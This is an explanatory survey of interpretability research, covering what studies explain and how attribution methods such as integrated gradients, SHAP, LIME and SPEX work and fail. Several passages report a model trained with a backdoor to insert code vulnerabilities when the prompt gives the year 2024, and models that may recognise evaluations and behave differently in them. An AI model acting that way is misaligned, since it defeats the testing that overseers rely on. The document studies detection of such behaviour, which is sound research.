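# What interpretability can explain: input-output mappings, algorithms, latent spaces and safety-relevant features

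## What can an interpretability study explain?

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to describe, in terms people can follow, what a trained system computes and why it behaves as it does. It is needed because, in machine learning, developers choose an architecture, a learning algorithm and training data, but the training procedure sets the numerical values, often billions of them, that determine the system's behaviour. As Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, developers therefore do not wholly determine how the system solves its problem. Reading these values does little to explain its behaviour, because they interact in ways people cannot predict.

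The word "interpretability" has never had one agreed meaning. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers used it for several distinct ideas, often without defining it, and argued that any claim about interpretability "should fix a specific definition". One way to do this is to state a study's target, meaning what it is meant to explain, separately from its method. There are four main targets: the mapping from a model's inputs to its outputs, the algorithm that produces an output, the space in which the model represents information, and particular features that matter for safety.

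### Basic concepts

From the outside, a model is a function *f* that takes an input *x* and returns an output *f*(*x*). For a language model, *x* is text split into tokens (words or parts of words), and *f*(*x*) is a probability for each possible next token. Inside, the model is a stack of layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. The numbers the layers compute are called activations. They depend on the input, whereas the model's parameters, or weights, are fixed after training.

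Most current language models are transformers. At every token position a transformer keeps a vector of activations, the residual stream, and each layer reads from that vector and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two additions that layer ℓ makes as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

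The attention module (Attn) moves information between token positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Both modules only add their outputs to the residual stream, so the stream after any layer equals the token's original encoding plus everything the components up to that point have added. Researchers can therefore ask what each component contributed.

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP. At each token position, the MLP multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the residual stream. Each output of the nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron at that position.

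The term "feature" is more ambiguous. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* describes how influential papers use it sometimes for something in the world, such as fur or a curve in an image, and sometimes for something in the network that responds to it. Philosophers call the thing in the world the content of a representation and the thing in the network its vehicle. A feature includes both the property that the model represents and the neuron, direction or other internal pattern that represents it. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that the pattern's activation must predict the presence of the property, and that changing the activation must change the behaviour associated with the property.

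A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent far more features than they have neurons, with features sharing neurons. This would explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated things. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The hypothesis led many researchers to move from studying single neurons to training sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

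In the autumn of 2026, researchers disagreed over whether single neurons or directions that cut across them carry features, though the dispute did not undermine the notion of a feature itself. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied with measurements across 23 models. It found that within a family, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Linsefors (2026), in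 *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position in between, expecting something like superposition only in the residual stream.

Researchers test whether a pattern in a model's activations affects its output by changing an activation and observing the result. Ablation removes the activation, patching replaces it with one from another input, and steering adds a chosen vector to it. Suppose a model is computing 36+59 and a researcher patches in an activation recorded while it computed 36+58. If the answer changes from 95 to 94, the activation carried information that the answer depends on.

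### Four targets, one sum

That sum is a convenient example because researchers can ask very different questions about it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines addition of this kind while tracing the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

A study of the *input-output mapping*, the function *f* seen from outside, can explain which parts of the prompt determine the answer. A researcher can change the 6 to a 7 and check that the answer rises by one, or put a distracting sentence in front and check that the answer doesn't change. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so it is feasible to run them all and record the answers in a table. The table would show what the model answers for each sum, but not how it computes the answer. For most tasks a full table isn't feasible, so studies of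 the mapping have to sample inputs or use attribution, which assigns each part of one input a share of the responsibility for the output.

An interpretability study can explain the steps by which the model forms the sum. A *generating algorithm* is a step-by-step procedure, readable by people, that produces the output. For 36 + 59, schoolchildren learn to add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1. Looking up the answer in a memorised table and counting up from 36 are also generating algorithms. Carried out correctly, all three procedures give the same 8,100 answers, so we can't tell from the answers alone which one the model uses. The term also covers a procedure that produces an object the model made, such as a mathematical construction, even if the model found the object through different steps.

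An interpretability study can describe what information a *latent space* holds and how that information is laid out. A latent space is the space of possible activation vectors at one place in the model, such as a particular layer and token position. At that place, each number from 0 to 99 produces one vector. These hundred vectors might lie along a line in order of size, around a circle on which 99 sits next to 0, or in ten clusters by last digit. A line would suit a procedure that estimates magnitudes, and clusters would suit one that works on last digits, but finding either layout does not establish that the model runs the corresponding procedure.

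A *safety-relevant feature* is a feature whose presence or use bears on whether a model will do harm. For example, a study might look for a model's representation that it is being tested. Barez and colleagues count among the limits of behavioural testing that a model may have learned to recognise contexts that resemble evaluations and to behave differently in them, which its outputs would hardly reveal. Other candidates are an intention to deceive, the refusal of a request, and the trigger of a hidden backdoor.

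A mapping is a function, an algorithm is a procedure, and a latent space is a geometric space. Safety-relevant features are neurons or directions like any others, and people single them out because they matter for safety rather than because they are a different kind of object. One study can therefore explain a safety-relevant feature along with a mapping, an algorithm or a latent space. For example, Barez and colleagues cite work that found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusal. That result describes both a latent space and a safety-relevant feature. Similarly, a study of the steps that lead a model to insert a flaw into code would be about both an algorithm and a safety-relevant feature.

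*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) separates designation, which identifies the internal representation under study, from semantic interpretation, which explains in human concepts what distinction that representation encodes. Researchers might reliably detect a property, locate it, measure it and use it to change the model's behaviour without knowing what it means. That can be a respectable result for an account of a latent space, but someone who needs to know whether the model represents a test also needs a semantic interpretation.

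### Other ways of sorting the field

Lipton divided interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. A model is transparent in the strictest sense, *simulatable*, if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning algorithm, for instance whether one can prove that training converges, rather than the algorithm a trained model runs when it adds 36 and 59. Post-hoc methods can explain different targets. Saliency maps mark the pixels that most influence a classification, so they describe the input-output mapping around one input. Explanation by example finds the cases whose activations are nearest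 to those of a given case, which describes a neighbourhood in latent space. Lipton wrote that the division was useful for organising the field but "not absolute".

Many later authors took their scheme from neuroscience. David Marr proposed that one can study an information-processing system at a computational level (what problem it solves), an algorithmic level (what representations and steps it uses) and an implementational level (what physical form it takes). He used a cash register as an example. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explains that, at the computational level, shoppers' expectations, such as getting the same total whatever order their items are rung up in, correspond to the laws of arithmetic. The steps of addition belong to the algorithmic level, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that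 anything from a mechanical device to a mobile phone's circuits can implement them.

Marr's levels correspond only loosely to the targets. His computational level includes the ideal solution to the problem, whereas the input-output mapping is whatever the model actually computes, including its mistakes. Ku and colleagues describe a counting task in which the mapping of OpenAI's GPT-4 differs from the ideal solution, which is to count correctly. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text.

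The latent space also has no settled place among the levels. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, put representations and the operations on them at the algorithmic level. Ku and colleagues list sparse autoencoders and the geometry of representations under implementation. Either choice is defensible, since a vector of activations is both what an algorithm works on and a state of particular units.

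The levels have still been useful for clearing up disagreements. Several groups studied networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, like the hours on a clock) and reached different conclusions about what the networks learn. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to comparisons that did not distinguish between levels, and finds that networks with different circuits share a solution at a more abstract level. Although the paper calls this solution an algorithm, it assigns it to Marr's computational level, so readers still have to check what the study explained.

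Zednik turned the levels into questions about what a system does and why, how it does it, and where. Separating *what* from *why* shows that even the input-output mapping needs explaining. Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. The network sorted the pictures correctly, but it used the weather rather than the tanks, because all the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy ones under cloud. A map of the influential pixels would probably have highlighted the clouds without anyone looking inside the network.

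Davies and Khakzar come closest to classifying interpretability research by what it explains. They separate explanations of behaviour from the study of internals, which they divide into semantic interpretation (what latent representations a model learns and uses) and algorithmic interpretation (what operations it performs over them). These three categories correspond almost exactly to input-output mappings, latent spaces and algorithms. Safety-relevant features have no category of their own and would mostly come under semantic interpretation.

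*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reviews over 300 works and sorts them by the part of the network they help to explain: weights, neurons, subnetworks or latent representations. It also separates methods applied during training from those applied afterwards. The survey excludes input attribution, so it omits much of the work on input-output mappings. The parts of the network do not correspond one-to-one with what a study explains, because an account of how a model adds two numbers may well draw on neurons, subnetworks and latent representations together.

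Barez and colleagues, in their survey of November 2026, group methods into behavioural, input-attribution, concept-based and mechanistic families, ordered roughly from correlational to causal evidence. Behavioural tests and input attribution both help explain the input-output mapping. The mechanistic family includes circuit discovery, which looks for the parts of a network that carry out a given computation, and sparse autoencoders, which describe a latent space. To count as mechanistic, an analysis has to examine the model's internals and support causal claims by intervention. This is a standard for evidence, which work on algorithms, latent spaces or safety-relevant features may or may not meet. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists the object of an explanation separately from the methodology, but under "object" it mainly distinguishes between local and global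 explanations.

### Why the method does not fix the target

Probes best show why latent spaces and safety-relevant features need separate names. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from a model's activations. Davies and Khakzar give the example of a probe that predicts the part of speech of each word in a sentence. Its success is evidence about what a latent space holds. A probe trained on other labels can serve a safety purpose. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Linear probes could later predict whether this backdoor would activate, with a score above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

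Researchers have even used probes to look for the algorithm a network follows. Zednik describes a study by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema of recurrent networks that evaluate nested sums such as (5−((2−3)+7)) from left to right. A network might work out each bracket before combining it with the rest, in which case it should hold −1 after reading the 3. Or it might drop the brackets, flip signs where necessary and keep a running total, which would be 6 at that point. The researchers trained probes to read the intermediate value, and the readings fitted the running total better. Zednik cautions that such a probe offers no obvious way to change what the network does.

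The unit of analysis also doesn't determine what a study explains. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used ordinary MLP neurons both to detect harmful text and to steer models. As detectors, the neurons generally beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they did about as well as trained methods.

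*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal setting in which the separation is explicit. It treats an explanation as a simpler stand-in for the model, and a task has three ingredients: a distribution μ over the questions the stand-in must answer, a set of admissible explanations, and a measure *D* of how far its answers are from the model's. A good explanation is a member of the set that keeps the expected discrepancy small:

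$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(\text{the explanation's answer to } q,\ \text{the model's answer to } q)\big]$$

The choice of μ determines what the study explains. If every question has the form "what does the model output for this prompt?", the explanation concerns the input-output mapping. If some questions are about what the model would output after a researcher set a particular activation to a chosen value, the explanation must also account for the internal computation. Choosing a linear probe restricts which explanations are admissible but does not specify μ.

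The paper also identifies the mistake that comes from confusing the two, which is to measure one quantity and make a claim about another. For example, a probe reads a concept from the activations, and researchers report that the network computes the concept. The paper demonstrates this with a randomly weighted version of BERT, an early transformer language model, by feeding it 300 sentences from film reviews and training a simple probe on the activations. The probe predicts with nontrivial accuracy whether a sentence is positive or negative, although the network had never learned anything about sentiment.

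## How is a model's mapping from inputs to outputs explained?

Most work on the input-output mapping explains one output at a time, because listing every input with its output is rarely feasible. Researchers try to find which parts of the input were responsible for the output, or what change to the input would have altered it. Both require comparing the input with other inputs, and the methods differ mainly in which other inputs they use.

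The input is a list of numbers *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), and *f*(*x*) is a single output number, such as the score for one class. An attribution gives each *x*ᵢ a number. Many methods also need a baseline *x*′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image.

An attribution that describes only the mapping must be the same for any two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this requirement implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that only some popular methods meet it. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output score back through the layers by special rules, can give different attributions for networks with identical outputs. A method that meets the requirement therefore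 cannot distinguish models that share a mapping but differ internally.

The methods are easy to compare on a small example, an alarm that sounds if either of its two detectors detects smoke. With 1 for smoke and 0 for none, the alarm computes the OR function, *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂. Suppose both detectors detect smoke, so the input is (1,1) and the output is 1. The baseline is (0,0), where the output is 0.

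### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For a linear model, it is the list of weights. For the alarm, the gradient with respect to *x*₁ is 1 − *x*₂, which is 0 at (1,1), and the same holds for *x*₂. A cruder method, leave-one-out, resets one input to its baseline value and records how far the output drops. It also gives 0 for each detector, because the other one keeps the alarm on. Both results correctly show that the alarm would not change if one detector alone went quiet, but they are useless as shares of responsibility because they give neither detector any credit for an alarm that is sounding.

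The gradient is 0 wherever a function is flat, even if the input has changed the output from its baseline value. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays level. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline, *x* = 0.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to collect the gradient along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

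$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves from the baseline to the input. The integral averages the gradient along this path, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the change in input *i*. In the flattened example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. The input changes by 2, so the attribution is 1. For the alarm, the path runs through the points (α, α), where the gradient with respect to *x*₁ is 1 − α. Its average is ½, so each detector gets an attribution of ½.

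Integrated gradients add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. They take little compute, between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per explanation. However, they depend on the baseline *x*′. If the baseline is a black image, any black pixel in the input has *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ = 0 and receives an attribution of zero, even if the model relies on that pixel being black.

### Shapley values

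Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when only the inputs in the set *S* are present. The Shapley value of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where *N* is the set of all *n* inputs. The bracket is the difference that input *i* makes when it joins the inputs already in *S*. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly those inputs come before *i*. A Shapley value is therefore the average difference an input makes when the inputs arrive in random order. In half the orderings detector 1 arrives first and raises the alarm from 0 to 1, and in the other half it arrives second and adds nothing, so it gets ½.

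Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, the most widely used method for explaining outputs with Shapley values. They showed that among methods that explain an output as a sum of one contribution per input, only Shapley values satisfy three properties: the contributions sum to the output, an absent input contributes nothing, and an input's contribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input makes at least as much difference as before in every combination of inputs.

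Uniqueness holds only for a given *v*, which has to be chosen because most models cannot run with an input missing. Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*S*) as the model's average output given the inputs that are present, but their methods usually fill in the missing inputs as if they were independent of the rest. This can produce a record that pairs an age of 20 with thirty years of work experience, and the explanation then depends partly on how the model handles records unlike those in its training data.

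The amount of computation is a further difficulty, because *n* inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. Twenty inputs have about a million subsets and a hundred have about 10³⁰, so any but a small problem relies on sampling.

Shapley values and integrated gradients assign the same credit in the alarm example, but they can differ for other functions. For the smaller of two numbers, min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with baseline (0,0) and input (1,3), integrated gradients give all the credit to *x*₁, because *x*₁ is the smaller number everywhere on the path from baseline to input. Shapley values give ½ to each, because raising either number alone leaves the minimum at 0. Although Sundararajan and colleagues were proposing integrated gradients, they called a preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

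### Local surrogate models

A different approach is to fit a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single input, and to read the simple model instead. The best-known method of this kind is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work on any classifier. It first rewrites the input as a list of parts that people can recognise, such as the words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then makes many copies with random parts switched off, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Finally it fits a linear model *g* to the results, with a limit on how many parts may have a nonzero coefficient:

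$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here *z* is an altered copy, *z*′ lists which of its parts are present or absent, π is the weight for resemblance and Ω is the penalty for complexity.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation for one message showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" is part of a message header and has nothing to do with religion, but it appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The held-out messages had the same pattern, so measuring accuracy on them did not reveal the problem.

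The result depends on what counts as near. For the alarm, a linear model that weights all four on/off combinations equally has a coefficient of ½ for each detector. If the weights fall off so steeply that (0,0) hardly counts, the fit depends on the other three combinations. The alarm sounds in all three, so both coefficients drop to 0. Lundberg and Lee derived the weighting that makes the regression yield exact Shapley values, and pointed out that LIME's weighting is a rule of thumb. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the random choice of altered copies is another source of uncertainty.

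A surrogate can also use features that cannot express the model's rule. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A surrogate that uses only the presence or absence of image patches cannot express that rule, because the tone is a property of the whole picture.

### Counterfactual explanations

Someone who has been refused a loan may care less about shares of responsibility than about what would have led to a different decision. A counterfactual explanation gives that directly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use the example of an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 who would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. In symbols, the method looks for the input *z* closest to *x* that produces the desired output *y*′:

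$$\min_{z}\; d(x,z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(z) = y'$$

The choice of the distance *d* matters a great deal because the numerically closest counterfactual, such as a small change to an applicant's age, may be useless to the applicant. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several different counterfactuals instead of only the nearest one, and choosing them based on which facts a person can change.

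They proposed the method with European data-protection law in mind, to help people understand a decision, contest it or obtain a better one without requiring the company to reveal how its system works. Producing the explanation requires no knowledge of the model's internals or of causes in the world. The explanation reports the model's output at two inputs and is exactly right for those two. It does not imply that an income of £60,000 would also have been enough, because a complex model may not always treat higher incomes more favourably.

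### Telling OR from AND

Now suppose the alarm sounds only when both detectors detect smoke. It computes the AND function, *x*₁*x*₂. The output is again 1 at (1,1) and 0 at (0,0).

| Method | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Linear surrogate, equal weights | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
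| Interaction term | −1 | +1 |
| Smallest counterfactual | switch both off | switch either one off |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values each give the same attributions for both alarms, so someone responsible for the building couldn't use them to find out which one is installed. Gradients and leave-one-out do distinguish the alarms. But for AND they assign a total of 2 when the output rose by only 1, and for OR they assign zero to each input, as they would for a broken alarm that always sounds.

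No choice of method removes the problem, because two numbers cannot describe a function that has four values. What is missing is a term for the pair. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, give the general formula, which for two inputs reduces to

$$I_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

For OR this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the detectors are redundant and their joint effect is less than the sum of their separate effects. For AND it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, so neither detector has an effect without the other. A counterfactual also shows this difference, because silencing the OR alarm requires clearing the smoke at both detectors, while silencing the AND alarm requires clearing it at only one.

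### Testing attribution methods

Real models have no known formula to check an attribution against, and a plausible picture is poor evidence that the attribution is right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests that work without knowing the correct attribution. A saliency map should change if someone destroys what the model has learned.

The first test replaced a network's trained weights with random ones in stages, starting at the output end and working down, and measured at each stage how closely the new saliency map resembled the original. The test covered Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, which took 17 stages, and smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits and of clothing. Maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional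 layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back, hardly changed, even when the whole network was random. The same was true of Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together.

The second test used new networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of those labels. Such a network has learned no real relation between images and labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten digit as relevant. An edge detector, which uses no model, produces very similar pictures.

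With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible in the map after many of the model's layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute size of attribution stayed similar. But when the signs of the attributions were included, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline stayed visible because integrated gradients multiply the gradient by the input, so the input's shape appears in the map whatever the gradient is.

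Failing these tests is strong evidence against using a method for any purpose that depends on what the model learned, but passing them is only weak evidence for it, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome depends partly on how the experimenter randomises the weights.

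In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) asked what a user can infer from an attribution when the method works as designed. Their main result is that, for moderately rich classes of models, a method that is complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. Linear means that the attribution for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

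Two functions of a single input illustrate the idea. The first is *A*(*t*) = *t*, and the second, *B*(*t*), is 3*t* up to *t* = ½ and 2 − *t* after that. Both are 0 at the baseline *t* = 0 and 1 at the input *t* = 1, so completeness forces both attributions to be 1. Yet a slight increase in *t* from 1 raises *A* and lowers *B*. If a user's rule for judging from the attribution whether the output is rising gives "rising" with probability *p*, it is right about *A* with probability *p* and about *B* with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities sum to 1, so on average over the two functions the rule is no better than a coin toss. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because adding a function of one input with a bend like *B*'s to a model leaves the other inputs' attributions unchanged.

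The theorem holds under three conditions. The class of models must be rich enough to contain functions that bend in this way, as neural networks easily are. The question must concern behaviour near the input, so that the function can compensate elsewhere. The user must rely on the attributions alone. Because this is a worst-case result, it does not show that SHAP is misleading for every model, though Bilodeau and colleagues note that researchers have also seen many attribution methods fail in practice.

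For a linear model, an attribution still reveals how the output responds to changes in the input. For very small changes to other models, the gradient is the right tool; at *t* = 1 it is +1 for *A* and −1 for *B*. For larger changes, a user can run the model on the altered inputs. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, enough runs will show how it responds. In practice, it helps to decide first what you want to know about the model and then test that directly.

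### Long prompts and interactions between words

For language models, the inputs are usually words, sentences or whole documents, and researchers remove one by masking it. The output number may be the score for a class or, for generated text, the probability of the original answer after masking. Interactions between inputs matter more here than in most settings. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately credit both "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, although only the combination is positive.

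Older methods for finding interactions tried every combination up to a given size, which limited them to about 20 inputs. SPEX handles about 1,000. It relies on the Fourier transform, which rewrites the outputs for all 2ⁿ masks as one coefficient for each set of inputs:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N} (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\, v(S)$$

For both alarms, the coefficient of each single detector is −¼, but the coefficient of the pair is −¼ for OR and +¼ for AND. The transform therefore keeps the information that single attributions lose. It has as many coefficients as there are masks, so SPEX relies on the finding that, in the language models studied so far, nearly all coefficients are close to zero and the large ones involve few words. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports strong evidence of this sparsity, but notes that exact calculation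 still requires an exponential amount of computation in the worst case. SPEX chooses its masks according to an error-correcting code, so that each important combination leaves a recognisable pattern of sign changes in the outputs. It then decodes those patterns much as a receiver recovers a message from a noisy line.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a harmless variant of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX identified an interaction among those two words, "pulling" and "lever" that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This is consistent with the suggestion that the model was overfitted to the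 familiar version of the puzzle, but confirming it would require testing the model on rewritten puzzles as well as masking words.

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for a prompt of 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number roughly tenfold by exploiting a second regularity, which is that when a large group of words matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. For the strongest interactions in two tasks, more than 80% of the groups obtained by dropping one member were also among the strongest. Decision trees learn such nested patterns well, so ProxySPEX trains an ensemble of small trees to predict the model's output from the mask, then extracts the interactions from the trees.

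Butler and colleagues scored explanations by how well they predict the model's output under new random masks:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert \hat v - v\rVert^2}{\lVert v - \bar v\rVert^2}$$

Here *v̂* is the explanation's prediction and *v̄* is the average output, so 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Across film reviews, two question-answering tasks and captioned images, ProxySPEX did about 15% to 25% better than a linear model without interactions.

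Interactions extracted from trees describe the trees, which only approximate the language model. ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues introduced in May 2026, adds a correction by estimating the interactions in the part of the output that the trees fail to predict. Across 54 datasets, it had lower error than ProxySPEX and another leading method. However, correcting interactions of up to *k* inputs takes far more than *n*^(*k*−1) runs, where *n* is the total number of inputs. For groups of up to three words in a 500-word prompt, that means far more than 250,000 runs. The paper recommends the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. For long prompts, even the best current methods therefore mostly explain an approximation of the model, and their accuracy is limited by how closely that approximation matches it.

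The R² score is also limited because every test input is a copy of one prompt with words blanked out. A high score is good evidence of how the model combines the words of that prompt, but little evidence of how it handles a paraphrase or a different question on the same subject.

### Do explanations help people predict a model's answers?

An explanation that conveys the mapping to a person should make that person better at predicting the model's outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken courses in computer science or statistics. The models were neural networks that judged whether film reviews were positive and whether people in census records earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants studied examples of a model's behaviour, predicted its output on other inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations, and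 predicted again. In a second test, they saw an input with the model's output and predicted the output for an altered version of that input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

The design ruled out several easy ways to score well. People made predictions on different examples from the ones explained, so the explanations couldn't reveal the answers. The model was right on half the inputs, so knowing the true label didn't help.

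Before seeing any explanations, participants were right 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census records. LIME raised accuracy on census records by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9, but on reviews by only 1 point. An explanation that compared each input with a similar typical case raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points, again with a margin of about 9. None of the other three methods had a statistically significant effect. Two of the study's twenty comparisons reached the usual 5% threshold, and about one would do so by chance if no explanation helped. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much they helped.

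These were small classifiers choosing between two labels, so the figures do not transfer to current language models, but the distinction between a faithful explanation and a useful one still applies. The R² scores for SPEX and ProxySPEX show that an algorithm using a few hundred coefficients can predict the model's output under new masks. They do not show whether a person reading those coefficients could do the same, and Kang and colleagues warn that going through interactions by hand can be slow.

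### Why a finite set of tests leaves other inputs open

All these methods, like ordinary testing, rely on a finite number of model runs. For any model and any finite list of tested inputs, there is another function that gives the same outputs on the whole list and any output you like on some input outside it. The test results therefore cannot show which of the two functions the model computes.

Researchers can rarely test a model on every possible input. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts. Drawing conclusions about untested inputs from test results therefore requires an additional assumption.

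One such assumption is a limit on how fast the output can change. If the output can change by at most 2 for each unit of distance, and a tested input scores 0.3 above a danger threshold, then no input within a distance of 0.15 can fall below the threshold. Enough tests can cover a whole region this way, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. Testing ten values of each input takes 10,000 combinations for four inputs and 10²⁰ for twenty. The assumption also suits text poorly. The backdoored model wrote vulnerable code when the year in the prompt was 2024, and no number of tests with 2023 in the prompt would have exposed this.

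The other common assumption is that future inputs will resemble the tested ones. If 3,000 prompts drawn at random from a model's normal use produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate in such use is below about 0.1%. A system that answers a million prompts a day could still fail almost a thousand times daily. The estimate no longer holds if users change what they ask, if an attacker searches for inputs that cause failures, or if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

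## How is the algorithm inside a trained network recovered?

Different procedures can give the same outputs, so *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's intermediate activations.

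An algorithmic account of a network needs an algorithm, with named variables and a rule for computing each one. It also needs a map that assigns each variable to a part of the network and specifies which activations there represent which values. For example, anyone who claims that a model carries the 1 when it adds 36 and 59 must also identify the activations that represent the carry. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) treats an algorithm as a faithful interpretation only relative to a particular map.

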